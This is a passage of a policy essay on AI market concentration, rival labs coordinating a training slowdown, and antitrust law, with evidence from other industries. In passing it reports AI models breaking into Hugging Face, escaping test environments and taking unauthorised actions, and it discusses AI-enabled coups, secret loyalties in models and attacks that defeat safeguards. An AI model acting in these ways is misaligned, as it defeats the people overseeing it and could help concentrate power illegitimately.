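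Choi and colleagues also find that competition can make firms release too late as well as too early. If real use is the best way to learn whether a technology is safe, and two firms' systems are alike, each firm may wait for the other to release first. This requires that the danger show up early and that a firm can undo it by withdrawing the product, which might be true of a faulty chatbot but not of stolen weights.

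A small industry is easier to monitor, as Vipra and Korinek point out. An agency with 60 inspectors could put 20 at each of three developers but only 3 at each of twenty. Having few companies doesn't guarantee good inspections, though. Boeing was one of only two makers of large airliners, and the FAA still failed to understand the software behind the 737 MAX crashes.

Vipra and Korinek add that if the alternative is breakneck competition, a monopoly by a responsible developer would be better, since society would have longer to prepare. But the responsible developer is hard to pick in advance. OpenAI was the clear leader when they wrote, and a rule that froze the market then would have held back Anthropic, which has since campaigned for stricter safety laws than OpenAI wanted.

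### The dangers of a small industry

Outside scrutiny may get weaker as models become more expensive to build. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that researchers without industrial amounts of compute can't reproduce or challenge a leading company's claims about its models. Many universities get their compute as credits from the same few cloud companies, and this dependence may influence what they study. Public funding for researchers' compute would help without adding competitors to the race.

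A regulator can also become dependent on the companies it oversees. With several developers, it can ask why one company found a danger that the others missed, and it can take a dangerous model off the market while customers switch to another. When the Commerce Department's export controls made Anthropic's best models unavailable to the public in June, customers could still turn to OpenAI or Google. If a single company supplied banks, hospitals and the army, officials would hesitate to withdraw its models, and the company would know they were reluctant.

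If everyone relies on a few models, everyone shares their flaws. Suppose 100 banks use AI to detect fraud, and each model has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If all the banks use the same model, there is a 1% chance each year that fraud detection fails at all 100. If they divide equally among five models that fail independently, the average number of banks affected is the same, but the chance of failure at all 100 in one year is 1 in 10 billion.

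In practice models are related, because developers train them on much of the same data and sometimes on the answers of one another's models. Vipra and Korinek describe how outsiders used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also broke the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Models from different companies can also depend on the same cloud provider. Adding more developers therefore protects against shared flaws only if they build differently.

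Choi and colleagues argue that variety also makes firms less likely to race to release their systems too early. If firms use similar technologies and one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, which makes going first more valuable.

Dependence also has ordinary costs. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed customers' access to GPT-3.5.

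The most serious argument against concentration, made in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), is that a small group could use AI to seize power. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refused. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. A developer could also build secret loyalties into models that the army or government then used, or keep for itself AI with unmatched abilities in strategy, weapons design and hacking.

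The last of these dangers depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone is on the same path. The wide lead that gives a careful developer time for safety would therefore also give an unscrupulous one time to take over. The two sides seem to disagree mainly because one is more worried about losing control of AI and wants the leader to have time to spare, while the other is more worried about AI's owners and wants a rival close behind.

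Having more developers would make exclusive access less likely, but only inspection could remove a hidden loyalty from a model the army had already bought. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policies forbid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Such a policy does little if the people who run the company break it.

Wide access carries its own risk of misuse. For example, suppose one user in ten billion would carry out a mass-casualty attack with a model in any given year. A billion users would then cause about one attack a decade, while ten thousand would cause about one every million years. But those ten thousand would have abilities that nobody else had. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether outsiders can contest and correct decisions.

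### Banks, airlines, reactors and emissions tests

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to study, so the nearest evidence on competition and safety comes from other industries.

Banks seem to take fewer risks when they have more to lose. In a 1990 study of large American bank holding companies, the economist Michael Keeley measured market power by the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value. This ratio fell when states let more banks compete. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. Keeley argued that banks are less likely to gamble with government-insured deposits when they could lose a valuable licence.

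Some of this applies to AI, since a developer worth a trillion dollars has good reason to avoid a scandal. But a developer keeps its value mostly by staying ahead of its rivals, not by being careful as a protected bank did. The banking result is also contested. Boyd and De Nicolò showed in 2005 that banks with market power can end up with riskier loans because they charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers to take bigger risks.

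In aviation, too, Nancy Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones later had more accidents and incidents, especially the smaller ones in the group. For AI, this is a reason to worry about challengers that are short of money, and about rules that strain their finances further. It is only weak support for monopoly, because the accident rate of American airlines kept falling after Congress ended the controls on entry in 1978. Airlines can also learn from one another's accidents, because independent investigators publish the causes.

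Nuclear power offers the best evidence that market pressure can improve safety. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. In a 2014 study, Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest, before and after the change. The divested reactors produced more electricity, and their safety records got no worse and on some measures improved. An unplanned shutdown costs a company that sells at market prices a lot of money, so safer operation was also more profitable.

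AI developers have a commercial incentive to make their models reliable, since customers leave a model that keeps failing. Profit may not give them the same incentive to prevent rare disasters, which don't affect sales until they happen. Federal inspectors also work permanently at every American reactor, and no AI developer has an equivalent. Hausman's study doesn't test the effect of having more firms, either, because a few buyers ended up running many reactors each.

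Competition among inspectors can be harmful. In a 2013 paper, Victor Bennett and three co-authors studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. This applies directly to proposals for private AI auditors, though not to AI developers. Having only a few auditors wouldn't solve the problem, because each would depend heavily on a few clients. A regulator could address both problems by assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose.

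### Rules that change one quantity and not the others

Each kind of rule probably affects the three quantities differently:

| Rule | Frontier developers | Gap between first and second | People able to use powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to license training data | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Safety duties on leaders only | May rise as followers catch up | Same if both carry the duty | Same |
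| Permit for each large training run | May fall | Widens if only one gets a permit | Same |
| Chip export controls | Fewer Chinese developers | Same between Anthropic and OpenAI | Falls if cheap open models become scarce |
| Ban on publishing parameters | Falls if open-weight developers quit | Same | Falls |
| Release to trusted partners first | Same | Same | Falls for some weeks |
| Use rules | Same | Same | Falls in the regulated fields |

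Data licensing requirements are the clearest example of rules that could concentrate the market without making it safer. In the entry model, an expensive bundle of licences drives out many small developers but hardly any frontier ones. The developers that leave weren't competing at the frontier, so their exit gives the remaining developers no reason to slow down.

Imposing duties only on the leading developers helps followers catch up. This increases competition but can reduce safety, because in most race models a closer follower makes the leader less careful. The extra tests these duties require should more than make up for this if they catch real dangers. If the tests are only paperwork, the duties add to the competitive pressure on leaders without protecting the public.

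Restrictions on open-weight models mainly limit access to those models. Open-weight developers trail the frontier by some months, so they put less competitive pressure on the leading developers than the leaders put on each other. The safety case for such restrictions must therefore depend on the risk of misuse, and on whether the abilities that could be misused are still rare by the time an open model has them.

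Chip export controls affect the number of developers worldwide, which is what matters if a catastrophe would cross borders. A merger of American labs wouldn't remove the Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the same objection to proposals for a pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The controls may give American developers more time, but nothing makes Anthropic or OpenAI spend it on safety while neither is ahead of the other.

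## Can rivals agree to slow training without forming a cartel?

Anthropic and OpenAI might both train more cautiously if each could be sure the other would too. A joint slowdown wouldn't have to push anyone out of the market, and it would ease the competitive pressure that leads models of AI races to predict bad outcomes. But competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are agreeing to give customers less, and American antitrust law treats agreements to limit output more harshly than almost anything else.

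### Why slow down together?

A developer that slows down alone pays the whole commercial cost and gets only part of the safety benefit. Suppose there are two companies, and each one that slows down lowers the risk of disaster by an amount worth $15 billion to each of them. Suppose also that a company that slows alone loses $20 billion in business to the other. Compared with both racing, each company is $30 billion better off if both slow down. If only one slows down, it is $5 billion worse off and its rival is $35 billion better off. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' position in these terms.

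In 2023 an open letter with tens of thousands of signatures asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) cites Anthropic's view that if one lab paused alone, the main result would be that another lab took the lead.

### From a petition to a lawsuit

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools a slowdown would need, such as ways to verify it, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

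Besides OpenAI's two-week pause, Anthropic stopped some of its training for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. On 3 September, five sponsors of the New York, California and Illinois safety laws called on the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026).

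Days later a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI quit the industry, accusing them of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. On 12 September Amodei published his plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI now speeds up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

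1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. He had written that some of this coordination would need government help, including a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

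In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue that the companies made the agreement "in public", and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

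The companies got little help from Washington. Senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Trump said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The administration's objection is compatible with Trump's, since a strict rule could ruin a company that a mild joint slowdown would protect.

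Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). There seems to have been no ruling in *Buist* and no exemption from Congress by early December.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", meaning the companies can't defend them by arguing that they had a good reason.

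The labs could cooperate in several ways, some much safer legally than others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists options from shared testing to a joint pause. The right-hand column below is a judgement about how courts would probably respond.

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Labs test each other's models or share accident reports | Rule of reason; low risk if they keep prices and release plans out of it |
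| Labs adopt common safety standards | Rule of reason; riskier if the standard shuts out a rival's type of product |
| Each lab decides for itself to pause | Legal, because there is no agreement |
| Labs separately hire the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test would halt another lab's work |
| Labs sign an agreement to pause together | Possibly illegal per se |

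Companies can use safety standards to shut out competitors. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the association that writes America's electrical fire-safety code and voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipe. A jury found that they had broken antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to grant them immunity. The leading AI labs could do something similar by agreeing that a safe developer must be able to switch off every copy of its model, a standard that no open-weight developer could meet.

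A joint pause might be found illegal even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence from an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court said that an industry that thinks competition is bad for it should ask Congress for an exemption. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the labs. But a company that relied on this argument would risk triple damages.

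The best-developed design for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. This gives a lab less reason to hide a failed test, since its rivals have to stop too. A leader's failed test could also halt a challenger that was about to overtake it.

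Felstead points out that a pause holds only if the labs commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, and that each of these steps would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. A vague understanding would be harder to attack in court, but also much easier to break.

*Buist* may depend on how vague the companies' understanding was. Several executives can share the opinion that the industry should slow down without promising one another anything. Lehane's statement about joint work is more useful to the plaintiffs, though that work might have been on testing or standards, which courts treat more leniently. The plaintiffs would also have to show that progress was slower than it would otherwise have been, and by how much. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and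 Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), that all of them may ask the government for regulation. A week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The pause would be legal if OpenAI decided on it alone.

### What would a waiver change?

How much antitrust protection rivals get for an agreement to slow training depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it doesn't currently intend to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Only Congress can block such suits.

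Damages in private lawsuits could be large. If a court found that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription 5% less valuable for a year, each subscriber would have lost $12. Losses for 50 million subscribers would total $600 million, which the law would triple to $1.8 billion. Each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. The $1.8 billion is about 2% of Anthropic's annual run rate, but nine times the revenue of a challenger that takes in $200 million a year. The legal risk could therefore keep small developers out of a safety pact that the leaders could afford to join.

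Congress could also reduce the antitrust risk. Under a 1984 law on joint research, companies that notify the government of a venture are judged under the rule of reason and face only single damages. A similar law for AI safety work would let the labs share more, and courts could still punish a disguised cartel.

Accounts differ on how much the companies asked for. Amodei described a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360 reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let the labs compare accidents and test results, but it wouldn't make it legal to agree on how fast to train.

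Most people who see a safety need for coordination want only narrow antitrust relief. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry has, but he opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that stop labs from using a pause as cover for ordinary collusion. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into replacing it.

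Some antitrust advocates don't think the labs need an exemption at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks without it. OpenAI and Anthropic easily paused separately in August, which supports their view up to a point. But those pauses lasted weeks and followed embarrassing incidents, when each company had its own reasons to stop. They are weak evidence that a lab would hold back for a year while its rivals carried on.

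Others think existing law is good enough. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance or quick review letters. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting officials trade off competition against safety at all, because officials have no expertise in safety and advocates of other causes would soon ask for the same treatment. A third said the labs had shown they couldn't be trusted with the job and wanted regulation instead.

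### Who gains from a slowdown?

The answer depends on who has to slow down and how the limit works. Suppose a challenger is eight months behind the leader and both normally progress at the same speed. The table shows progress in months of work at that speed.

| Limit, in force for one year | Leader's progress | Challenger's progress | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
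| Leader goes at half speed | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Nobody trains anything new | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Nobody may pass the leader's current level | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A limit on the leader alone closes most of the gap, although the challenger would probably progress somewhat more slowly than this assumes, since it would have less to copy. A freeze keeps every developer at its current level. Halving everyone's speed leaves the same gap in ability, but the challenger needs 16 months to reach the leader's current level instead of eight. A common ceiling applies to everyone, as a freeze does, but it closes the gap because the challenger can keep improving until it catches up.

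Amodei has argued for both kinds of slowdown. In the August argument that Kahn reported, he favoured slowing the frontier companies. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Preserving those advantages makes coordinated pacing attractive to the labs, but it is also what a freeze would do.

A joint slowdown can also be very profitable. Suppose two equal developers each earn $60 billion a year and spend $20 billion on their next models. Much of each developer's spending only offsets the other's. If both halve it, neither gains or loses customers and each keeps another $10 billion. A cartel with no interest in safety would want the same deal. One way to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel would be to require the developers to spend the savings on safety research, which would remove most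 of the profit from slowing down.

Some facts count against the cartel reading. Google and SpaceXAI would be agreeing to stay behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which a company interested only in market share would be reluctant to do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put off its stock market listing this year while it continues its safety work.

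A pact between the four companies would also leave everyone else free to catch up. The makers of open-weight models in China haven't signed anything, so the second row of the table would apply to them. Cartels often fail for this reason. But Amodei also wants the United States to maintain its chip export controls. If the leaders moved at half speed and the controls cut the Chinese developers to half speed too, the gap would stay at eight months. There is a safety or security argument for each policy, but together they could protect the leaders, which a slowdown alone wouldn't do.

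### A pact, a supervised pact or a law

| | Private pact | Pact with government supervision | Public rule for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sign | Companies that sign | Everyone above a set size |
| Antitrust risk | High | Low only if Congress grants an exemption | Very low |
| Who writes the limits | The leading labs | The labs, with officials' approval | Legislators and regulators, under lobbying |
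| Who checks | Evaluators the labs choose | Officials, or evaluators they approve | Officials, or evaluators they approve |
| Main danger to challengers | Terms that suit the signatories | The same terms, with legal protection | A limit or threshold that favours large firms |

A private pact between developers is the quickest restriction to set up and the easiest to abandon. It probably does the least to entrench the leaders, because it can't bind outsiders, but it is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. The state legislators who asked for one can't protect the signatories from federal law.

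Supervision makes a pact safer for the companies but not necessarily for their customers. In the early 1970s the Civil Aeronautics Board approved agreements in which large airlines jointly cut flights on busy routes. This saved the airlines money but left passengers with less choice. The supervisor of an AI pact would need the power to reject provisions that hurt challengers without reducing a danger, and would have to let newcomers join on the same terms as the founders. An expiry date would also help, since the labs would have to justify the pact on safety grounds again to renew it.

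A public rule avoids most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with anyone. It also answers the complaint that private companies shouldn't decide this among themselves. By November Amodei had moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from designing its successors without people, and pacing of the frontier. He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He also says the White House has backed steps similar to embedded evaluators in its Accord on Super Intelligence, so the administration seems to object more to the exemption than to outside scrutiny.

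Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and wouldn't let companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both positions would cost Anthropic money and do little to keep out rivals, so they are better evidence of his sincerity than the request for a waiver.

A speed limit's effect on challengers would depend on how it is written. Suppose the leader has 500,000 chips and a challenger has 50,000. If each may use 20% of its chips to develop new models, the leader gets 100,000 and the challenger 10,000, so the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. If each may use at most 10,000 chips, both can use the same number. The leaders would presumably lobby for the percentage limit. They would have a decent argument, since an equal cap would bring more developers to the frontier at the same time, and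 the race models suggest that this is dangerous unless the cap holds.

An American rule would apply to the largest developers in the United States and to anyone who sells there, but the US government can't inspect training runs in China. Unless China agreed to the same limits, even a uniform American law would work in the world market like a limit on only the leading developers.
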